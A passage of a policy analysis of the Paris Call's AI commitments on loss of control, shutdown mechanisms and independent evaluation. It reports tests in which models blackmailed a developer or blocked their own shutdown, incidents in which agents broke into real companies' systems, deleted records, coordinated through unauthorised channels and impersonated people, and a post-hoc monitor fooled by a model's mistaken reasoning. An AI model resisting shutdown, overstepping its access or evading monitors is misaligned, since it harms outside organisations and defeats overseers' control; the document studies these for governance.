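People could still stop a model that acts badly on its own unless it also avoided detection, copied itself elsewhere or resisted correction, or its developer was too slow or too poorly equipped to intervene. The ministers at Seoul listed several of these conditions, but the Paris signatories went straight from the causes to loss of control without mentioning any of them.

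Misuse differs from loss of control because a person supplies the harmful aim. The developer can train the model to refuse, filter its answers or close the user's account, and the police can look for a culprit. Loss of control may involve no malicious user, so the developer has to rely on better training, sealed environments, monitoring and some way of shutting the model down. The harm can also begin inside the company before it has released anything. The White House promises on testing and reporting would not have covered such a case.

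People do not always distinguish between the two dangers. *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses "crisis of control" for both terrorists with AI-designed weapons and models that "go rogue". The Call's wording distinguishes between them more carefully.

### Companies and governments sign the same sentence

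Loss of control is therefore not a new subject, and it already appeared beside misuse at Bletchley. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments described the danger in documents that no company had to accept, while the companies promised to manage severe risks they chose themselves. The Paris Call is new in that the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the same sentence on loss of control as France and Canada.

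This makes it harder for those companies to argue later that loss of control is speculative or not their responsibility. Outsiders can also check the promised common framework, if it appears. If it has tests for weapons and cyberattacks but none for loss of control, the signatories will not have built what they described.

The gain came with narrower support. The United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models, both accepted the Bletchley wording, but neither has signed the Call.

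### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, much of the evidence for this risk came from staged tests. Goldstein mentions two from 2025. In one, an Anthropic model that learned it would be shut down tried to blackmail its creator over an affair. In the other, OpenAI's o3 wrote code to block its own shutdown. Nobody outside the tests was at risk. In the summer of 2026, companies began to disclose that models had broken into real organisations' systems.

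OpenAI was first, on 21 July. Its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and compromised the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and said that AI agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Less than four months later, OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call.

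Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth. By then Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it had no internet access. In fact it did, because of an error in environments that an outside testing company, Irregular, had built. The models behaved in different ways:

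- **Claude Opus 4.7** came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and attacked it, downloading user data and deleting records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
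- **An internal research model** broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Meta and Google had similar cases, both in tests that Irregular ran. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another company's systems after a configuration error gave it internet access. Irregular said that the same fault had affected Anthropic, and that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment.

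Google's case happened in May but became public only when the Wall Street Journal reported it on 18 September. Gemini got into the protected systems of three companies, one by guessing passwords and the others with login details it had found in a public repository, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, said the model stopped each time it realised the company was real. Google and Meta have disclosed much less than Anthropic, which published the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, a research non-profit, access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

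The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases resulted from faults at one testing company, so they are not three separate containment failures. They are better evidence of how models from different developers behave once containment has failed. Several models continued for hours against targets that a careful person would have checked.

### Mistake or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated, and seemed to have believed it. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they pursued the task recklessly.

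The change is based largely on experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers restarted the model at various points and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of the evidence without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

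Anthropic traces part of the problem to a choice it made in training. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another version without them. Employees found the version without the exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision it now calls a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In this case, what the Call terms "model misalignment" came partly from an ordinary product decision.

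The incidents support the first part of the Call's causal chain, in which autonomous and misaligned models cause harm that nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence for loss of control in the full sense. In the Anthropic cases, nobody was watching, so nobody tried and failed to stop a model. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It found no sign that Claude had hidden its actions, worked with other models or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. The models were also running without the safeguards of Anthropic's public products and had been instructed to attack something.

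People can correct a model only if they learn that something is wrong, and one of Anthropic's findings bears on whether they would have learned of the Mythos 5 attack. The company tested a monitoring system that reviews transcripts after the event. The system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated the model's mistaken written claim that the environment was simulated as true. With the model's reasoning removed, the system flagged about half.

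The OpenAI case comes closer to a real loss of control. The models worked together through channels OpenAI had not authorised. In early July the company's security team rebuilt the system the models were using, without understanding what they had been doing with it. Within days the models had found a way to communicate again, and OpenAI did not uncover the full extent of the activity until 19 July. For a couple of weeks the company had failed to correct the models' behaviour, though it could still shut them down once it knew what to look for.

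Another case occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that one agent created fake online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*), so a configuration error cannot explain this case. Of the 19 events that went beyond the scope of the test, two involved a model from OpenAI and the other 17 involved another developer's models. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but that hour does not include the time between the agents' first unauthorised act and the discovery.

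### Is the term too vague to commit anyone?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that a company can sign a sentence about "loss of control" without giving anything up. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

The sceptic is right about the wording. The Paris Call does not define loss of control, name a test for it, or set a level of risk that a model must stay below. It also does not define the "AI control incidents" on which the signatories want to share information. It leaves measurement to standards and evaluation tools that do not exist yet.

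The Call's wording allows signatories to disagree about whether the Mythos 5 case was a loss of control. One could say it was, because a model attacked real organisations that no person had chosen as targets. Another could say that the model stuck to its assigned task and that its developer could have switched it off at any time. In about six weeks, Anthropic itself moved from a mostly operational explanation to one based on misalignment, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

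Misuse is easier to define and measure than loss of control, although the Call defines neither. Governments have long-standing legal definitions of chemical and biological weapons, and evaluators can measure whether a model helps a novice to make one. For loss of control, evaluators have to measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, in situations realistic enough that the model does not treat them as a test.

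Anthropic has shown that some measurement is possible. It built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Signatories could put such figures into a common format and track them across models.

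But the figures are hard to interpret. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in normal use. When the models did something harmful, they had written that some or all of the situation was fake, which was correct because it was a simulation. Anthropic is reluctant to rank its own models precisely on the results. Developers that built their own versions of such a test could get very different numbers for similar models. This is a good argument for a common method, and also a reason to expect that agreeing on one will take time.

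The clause commits signatories to work together on loss of control, but does not oblige any of them to keep the risk below a given level. Firmer obligations would have to come from elsewhere, such as the EU rules that already cover the risk, or the developers' separate promise to be able to shut models down, which does not depend on how anyone defines loss of control.

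## What do developers promise about stopping a model?

The developers who signed the Paris Call promise to have "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The promise also covers models that are still in training or that only the company itself uses. The text from the Government of the Netherlands gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples. It attaches no condition to this promise, unlike the preceding promise to support independent evaluation. None of the three earlier texts has an equivalent promise.

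### The shutdown clause, part by part

Engineers call a device fail-safe if it moves into a safe state when it breaks. On a train with air brakes, pressure in the brake pipe holds the brakes off, so a leak stops the train. Under this definition, the clause requires a mechanism that halts the model whenever the mechanism breaks. But people also use "fail-safe" loosely for any emergency switch, and the signatories did not define the term. A company might therefore use the looser meaning to defend an off switch that could break and leave the model running.

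The three examples run from mild to severe. A developer restricts a model by cutting off its internet access or taking away some of its tools, pauses it by suspending work that can resume later, and shuts it down by ending the work altogether. The more natural reading is that a developer must be able to shut a model down, since the purpose of the mechanisms is "to shut down", but may choose a milder step when that is enough. A company could still argue that it only needs to be able to do one of the three. Developers promise only that they will be able to stop a model's operations, not that they will delete it or leave it switched off.

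The mention of training and internal use closes a gap in the White House commitments, whose promises on testing and reporting applied only at public release. Many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests inside companies, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A switch that worked only on the public service would not have helped in those cases. A model can also do damage before its training is finished. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and software rewards it for succeeding, and those tasks may require it to run programs and use tools.

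"Within their control" is the clause's main limit. A developer can't switch off a copy of an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, so no developer could honestly have promised more. Among the signatories, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs offer models for download, and Hugging Face can take a model off its site but can't remove it from the computers of people who already have it. The Call addresses downloaded copies only in a separate sentence, where developers acknowledge the risk that people will strip out safeguards.

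The limit also covers other cases. A thief who steals a model's weights can run them on his own machines. Many customers reach a model through another company's cloud service, and whether the developer can end those sessions depends on contracts that outsiders seldom see. The most awkward case is a model that has copied itself to a computer its developer does not run. That copy is arguably outside the developer's control, so the promise may not apply in the loss-of-control scenario people fear most. A stricter reader could reply that the developer should have been able to stop the model before it copied itself.

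The clause does not specify how quickly a mechanism must stop a model, how often a company should test it, or when it must be in place. A mechanism that takes a few seconds and one that takes several hours could both meet the requirement.

### Being able to stop and having to stop

A promise about stopping a model can cover the ability to stop it, a trigger stated in advance, or an obligation to stop once the trigger occurs. The Paris Call covers only the ability. At Seoul, companies promised to state a trigger in advance and, in an extreme case, to stop.

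The idea behind the Seoul promise had already appeared in the UK government's 2023 guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which recommended that companies set risk thresholds, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be "prepared to pause development or deployment" if those safeguards were not in place. The Seoul companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This is the strongest promise about stopping in any of the four texts.

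However, each company judges itself, as in the rest of the Seoul procedure. METR lists conditions for halting development among the elements the companies' safety frameworks share.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) contains such a rule. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, with no vote for anyone outside OpenAI.

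OpenAI came close to that upper level in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company determined on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI kept the model but applied its strictest security rules, monitored all use of Astra with tools, and paused many Astra jobs until it had moved them to better-protected systems. This is consistent with the Seoul promise, under which a company has to give up a model only if no safeguard is sufficient. It also suggests that companies will rarely give one up, because they can nearly always propose another safeguard.

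| Text | Ability to stop | Stated trigger | Obligation to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments | Only implied | Yes, a threshold that each company sets | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the threshold |
| 2025 Paris declaration | No | No | No |
| Paris Call | Yes, for operations within the developer's control | No | No |

The companies that made the White House commitments agreed to look for dangerous capabilities but did not commit to any particular response if they found them. The 2025 Paris declaration, which was signed by governments, does not cover stopping a model.

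The Paris Call does not replace the Seoul commitments, so the five companies that signed both have promised to be able to stop, and to stop if their own thresholds require it. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI have made only the second promise, which comes from Seoul. A company can hardly keep that promise without some way of halting a training run, but the Seoul commitments don't require the method to work quickly or when something else has broken.

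### How a developer stops a large model

A model is a large file of numbers that acts only while computers are running it. A developer may be training the same model on one group of machines, testing it on another, running it for employees on a third, and serving it to customers around the world, so stopping it takes several steps.

The developer has to halt the training jobs. Developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains, so they can restart from the latest copy and lose only the training done since then. Staff then have to end the sessions in which employees or customers are using the model, including those in which it is working unattended. They also have to revoke its access by cancelling the passwords and digital keys it has been using and closing its routes to other systems. Otherwise, a program the model started earlier may keep running after the model has stopped. Finally,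 they may want to secure the model file. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" its research prototype, according to a statement quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

Someone also needs the authority to do all this, possibly in the middle of the night and even if it wastes a great deal of computing time. The rules OpenAI announced in August address this. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says they must pause the run immediately if they can't, while OpenAI says only that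 they "are expected to pause the activity".

This rule is a trigger in the full sense, and it is more useful in an emergency than the Seoul thresholds because the people on duty must stop unless they can show that nothing is wrong. But it is an internal rule, which OpenAI can change at any time.

Developers also need rules for restarting a stopped model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a model's session and alert the employee using it, who then decides whether the alarm was false and the work can continue. This is convenient for false alarms, but it gives the decision to the person who most wants the task finished. OpenAI later took a stricter view of training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before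 continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Paris Call has no provision on who may order a stop or who may lift one.

### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI has stopped work on its models several times since July. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced that pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

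The next stop followed a failure of the safeguards. On 20 September, a research model was trying to answer a question in an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to contact a chatbot outside the company. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person acknowledged it three minutes later, and the automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

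If that alert was of the highest priority, the August rule gave staff half an hour to clear it or pause the run. They took about five times as long, even though a person had seen the alert almost at once. A month after tightening its procedures, one of the best-funded developers in the world had a shutdown mechanism that did not work when it was needed. The incident did little damage, but it answers the common objection that companies give up nothing by promising to be able to stop a model, because they can always switch off their own computers. The model kept running when the mechanism broke, which is the opposite of "fail-safe" in the strict sense of the term the Paris signatories would use in their promise seven weeks later.

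In late September OpenAI announced that it had suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI said it would resume after validating its repairs and trying harder to break them. It would not continue training the model involved and planned to start a new run instead.

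OpenAI announced a new halt system on 9 November, the day it signed the Paris Call. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs in which a model is producing output, whether for training, testing or data processing, and can stop them. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how a stop works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under observation. When it finds a problem, it either raises an alert or orders a pause, depending on the risk.
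2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
3. The job has to request permission each time it wants more output from the model. At its next request, the software that runs the model checks the job's status and refuses.

A complete stop takes at most 35 seconds from the order. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room crashes, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. The protection already covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services are outside Control Room and have their own procedures for taking a model offline.

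The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Under the August rules, those two steps could take an hour. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing, as Nolan reported, so a faster switch would not have helped much there. OpenAI has since automated the decision to stop in one case. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers its safeguards from training to deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese report on these measures, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

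OpenAI is so far the only signatory known to have described a system that closely fits the clause. It had strong reasons of its own to build one after the summer. The shared date is weak evidence that the Paris Call influenced OpenAI, since work on such a system must have begun well before 9 November.

### Anthropic's delay and the staff letter

Anthropic took a different approach and postponed a model that it had not yet begun to train. In August it had seen no need for a pause like OpenAI's. Its safeguards, it said at the time, prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from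 an enormous quantity of text and other data.)

Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, according to the passage on the delay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. It mainly wanted to align the model better and protect its weights better. Protecting the weights also matters to the Paris promise, because a developer can't shut down a stolen copy. No actual or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

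Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect using its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the model the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The group considers this figure a slight underestimate.

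The two assessments are compatible because one concerns Anthropic's position among its competitors and the other concerns when AI becomes dangerous. The forecast depends on a highly uncertain model, and the group behind it wants a much longer, internationally negotiated pause. The group views the 14-day wait more favorably. It estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

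Outsiders have little way of checking what Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to spend the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei considers halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes safe AI is possible, and says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That condition depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

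Amodei's argument about competitors helps explain why so few companies promise to stop. In July, staff at the leading developers published a letter about this problem, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and there were more than 1,200 by the next. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

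The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now. Experts told her that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals, so the companies want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone. The Paris Call does not provide for such a body. Its shutdown clause concerns each developer's own models, and a company that used its shutdown mechanism would have no assurance that its competitors would stop too.

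### A worked example

Suppose a developer lets its engineers use an unreleased model to write software. The model has permission to work in only one code library. Monitoring then shows that the model has found a password in an old file and used it to open the company's payroll database. The developer has signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, as Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI have.

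The White House commitments don't require a company to stop an unreleased model that shows an unexpected capability. The promises on red-teaming and public reports don't yet apply, because the company has not released the model. The company may have to tell governments or other companies about the capability, but it could do that while the model kept working.

Under the Seoul commitments, the company has to consult its own safety framework. A model that reads payroll records without permission is worrying, but it would probably fall below any threshold for severe risk, and some frameworks might not cover such behaviour at all. If the model did reach a threshold, the company would follow its own procedure for that case. It could remove the model's network access, decide that this reduced the risk enough, and continue. It would have to give up the model only if no safeguard was enough.

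The 2025 Paris declaration has no bearing on the case, since it set no duties for developers.

Under the Paris Call, a company must have a mechanism that can end any session or training run of a model, but it doesn't have to use it. If managers let a model finish its work because a deadline is close, they may be reckless, but the company has kept its promise. If they ordered the model to stop and it kept running because the company had never built a working mechanism, the company would have broken its promise.

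OpenAI faced a milder version of this choice in the summer. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, it saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and paused access. It restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring. None of the four texts required OpenAI to do this, and the Paris Call would not have required it even if OpenAI had already signed.

The model might also copy its own weights to a rented server abroad before anyone reacts. The developer could then shut down every session in its own data centres and have a good argument that it had kept its promise, even though the copy was still running.

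## How far do developers commit to independent evaluation?

The developers who signed the Paris Call promised to support independent evaluation, which means testing of a model or of its developer's safety measures by people outside the developer. They attached four conditions to this promise. They will support such evaluation "where appropriate", where it is "proportionate to the risk", again "as appropriate", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". They attached no conditions to the next promise, which is about shutting models down.

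A company that tests its own model has an incentive to find it safe, because a bad result can delay a product. Outside testers have less of that incentive, and they may know things that the company's staff do not. Their tests can still mislead. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

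### Outside testing in the earlier texts

The White House text is the oldest of these commitments and contains the plainest promise. Companies agreed to "internal and external red-teaming" and to draw on "independent domain experts" for all major public releases of the models it covers, without adding "where appropriate". When reporting test results publicly, they could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

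It was also a small promise. A biologist who spends a week trying to make a model explain how to produce a virus counts as an independent domain expert, even if the company picks her, pays her, decides what she sees and tells her nothing about its security or monitoring. PBS's report from the day of the announcement, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, noted that the commitments "don't detail who will audit the technology".

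At Seoul, companies repeated the promise of external red-teaming, now "for severe and novel threats". They also mentioned "independent third-party evaluators", which the White House text had not, but promised them little. Under commitment I in AGORA's copy, risk assessments "should" consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". Those results could come from independent evaluators or home governments, among others, but apart from red-teaming, no company promised to let outsiders carry out evaluations.

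Commitment VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", is just as weak but broader. It covers outside involvement in judging a model's risks, whether the company's safety framework is good enough, and whether the company follows that framework. The last of these is close to what a financial auditor does. The Paris developers promised to support only "the evaluation of models".

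The 2025 Paris declaration does not mention testing models. The word "audit" appears once in the Élysée's text, in a list of fields where the new public-interest AI platform would support projects. The Élysée's draft, which the Council of the European Union sent to delegations on 7 February, had no evaluation clause either, so nobody removed one in the final days before the declaration.

### Two promises that do not match

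The Paris Call contains two promises about outside evaluation. In the Dutch government's version, all signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment covers a model's whole life and includes oversight by those authorities and "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". It is not qualified by "where appropriate". The developers' own promise, two paragraphs later, has four conditions.

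On a hopeful reading, the general promise applies in full to developers because they are signatories. They would then have accepted outside evaluation from training to retirement, and the clause specific to developers would only add some further help. That would be close to the mandatory testing that the leaders behind the September call wanted.

The weaker reading is more natural, though. In the general clause, the signatories promise to comply with standards, and third-party evaluation is a way to ensure they do. Where no authority has set or recognised a standard, an evaluator has nothing to check. Developers also have their own list of promises, and readers of legal documents usually let a specific provision prevail over a general one. If the general clause already obliged developers to accept evaluation in every case, the four conditions would have no purpose.

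Even on the weaker reading, the general clause could become important. It also covers standards that an authority merely recognises, so a government could trigger it without passing a law. Suitable standards are beginning to appear, such as AEF-1, a set of terms for outside evaluations that some evaluators already use. If a French or Canadian authority recognised AEF-1, OpenAI and Anthropic would have promised to comply with it strictly and to let outsiders check. The companies might answer that only American authorities are "competent" for them, a question the signatories did not settle. Where a law already requires outside evaluation, the developers' conditions do not weaken that requirement.

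### What a company could refuse

Take a university laboratory that asks a signatory for two months with an unreleased model, with the safeguards removed and with the right to publish. The company could turn it down on any of these grounds:

- The model is not dangerous enough for such a long test to be proportionate.
- The laboratory is not "qualified". The Call does not define the word, which is hard enough to define that the EU's AI Office held a workshop on it, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.
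- The company normally gives outsiders only the public version, so deeper access would not be consistent with its existing practices.
- Another evaluator is already testing the model, so a second test would not be appropriate.

These answers might be unreasonable, but none would clearly break the promise. The reference to existing practices requires least of the companies that have done least, since a developer that has never used outside evaluators has no practice to follow. "Support" is also vague, since a company could provide money or free computing time while giving the evaluator no more access than a customer has.

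Refusing every evaluator would be harder to defend. If evaluation has to be proportionate to the risk, a company needs better reasons to turn evaluators away as its models become more dangerous. After the break-ins of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could plausibly describe its strongest models as low-risk. Existing practices can also improve. If most developers give evaluators deep access in two years, a company that offers much less will find it harder to use existing practices as an excuse.

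### What makes an evaluation independent?

An evaluator outside a company can still depend on it. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on this subject, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the well-known researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which evaluate models and would benefit from better access. The letter's conditions go further than most companies have gone so far, so they are a useful standard for judging companies' commitments.

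Who chooses and pays an evaluator matters because an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The signatories of the letter do not object to the company paying its evaluator, but they do object to payment that depends on the findings, to ownership or control by a frontier developer, and to other significant business between evaluator and developer. They also want evaluators to be confident that their funding will continue after an unflattering report, and to have reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits. A developer should bring in several evaluators with different expertise, which would also make it harder to rely on a friendly one.

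An evaluator's access determines what she can find. Through the public interface, she sees what a customer sees. If the model refuses to help with a weapon, she learns that the refusal worked that time, but not what the model could have told her. With a version that has no safeguards, she can measure what the model is able to do, which matters because people who steal the model and skilled users may get round the safeguards. If she can also see internal records and question staff, she can check claims about the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. The letter's signatories want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

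Time matters because evaluators have to try different instructions, tools and amounts of computing power to draw out a frontier model's best performance, a process known as elicitation. A team with three days may conclude that a model can't do something that another team would get it to do in three months.

Evaluators also need the right to publish, because without it they are in effect private consultants. Under the letter's conditions, a company could ask for redactions only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could publish their evidence as well as their findings, and could speak directly to the company's board.

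The Paris Call meets few of these conditions:

| Test of independence | What the letter's signatories want | What the Paris Call contains |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | No ownership by developers, no other significant business with them, no payment tied to findings | "Qualified independent evaluators", with no definition and no rule on who chooses or pays them |
| Access | The same as senior staff doing comparable work, with exceptions for third parties' data | No level of access, only consistency with existing practices |
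| Time | No minimum period | No minimum period; the general clause covers the whole life of a model |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after limited redactions | "Non-sensitive findings", with no rule on who decides what is sensitive |
| Protection from retaliation | Legal protection and secure funding | Nothing specific to evaluators |

The governments' promise on whistleblowers might help an evaluator who faced retaliation. It covers "employees and other relevant stakeholders", which could plausibly include outside evaluators, though confidential channels for raising concerns would not replace a lost contract.

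Weak evaluation can also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company can cite a reassuring report even if the evaluator could not have found any problems.

### A standard format and a shared repository

All signatories promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and they also promise a shared repository. The promise to publish has fewer conditions than the developers' promise to support evaluation.

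Results are hard to compare without such a format. Two teams can give the same model the same hacking exercise and get very different scores because one allowed ten attempts and the other only one, or because only one provided a programming tool. A table showing only the scores would make a difference between tests look like a difference between models. A useful format would have to include the settings, tools, number of attempts and scoring method.

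Government evaluators have already agreed on part of this. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* covers a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and the work around it. The participating institutes agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, describe each evaluation separately, give estimates of uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They considered report templates useful, but attendees could not agree on how flexible they should be. A rigid template makes results easier to compare but may not suit both a chemistry quiz and a week-long test of an autonomous agent. Eleven months later, the Paris signatories promised a standard format without saying how they would resolve this disagreement.

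Some of the protocols and testing tools that the repository might hold lose their value once they are public. A model may learn the answers to a published test in training and then score well without being more capable. A detailed protocol for getting weapons advice out of a model would also help people who want the advice. Canada's AI safety institute has proposed "selective disclosure", in which evaluators state openly what they tested and how, but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks. If the signatories follow that approach, the repository will contain methods and summary results but few of the most sensitive tests.

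### The network of government evaluators

The Canadian proposal came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories name no other evaluation body, and they give this one no new task or funding.

Government institutes and offices founded the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). In their mission statement, they committed to advancing AI safety, helping governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggesting ways to reduce those risks. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

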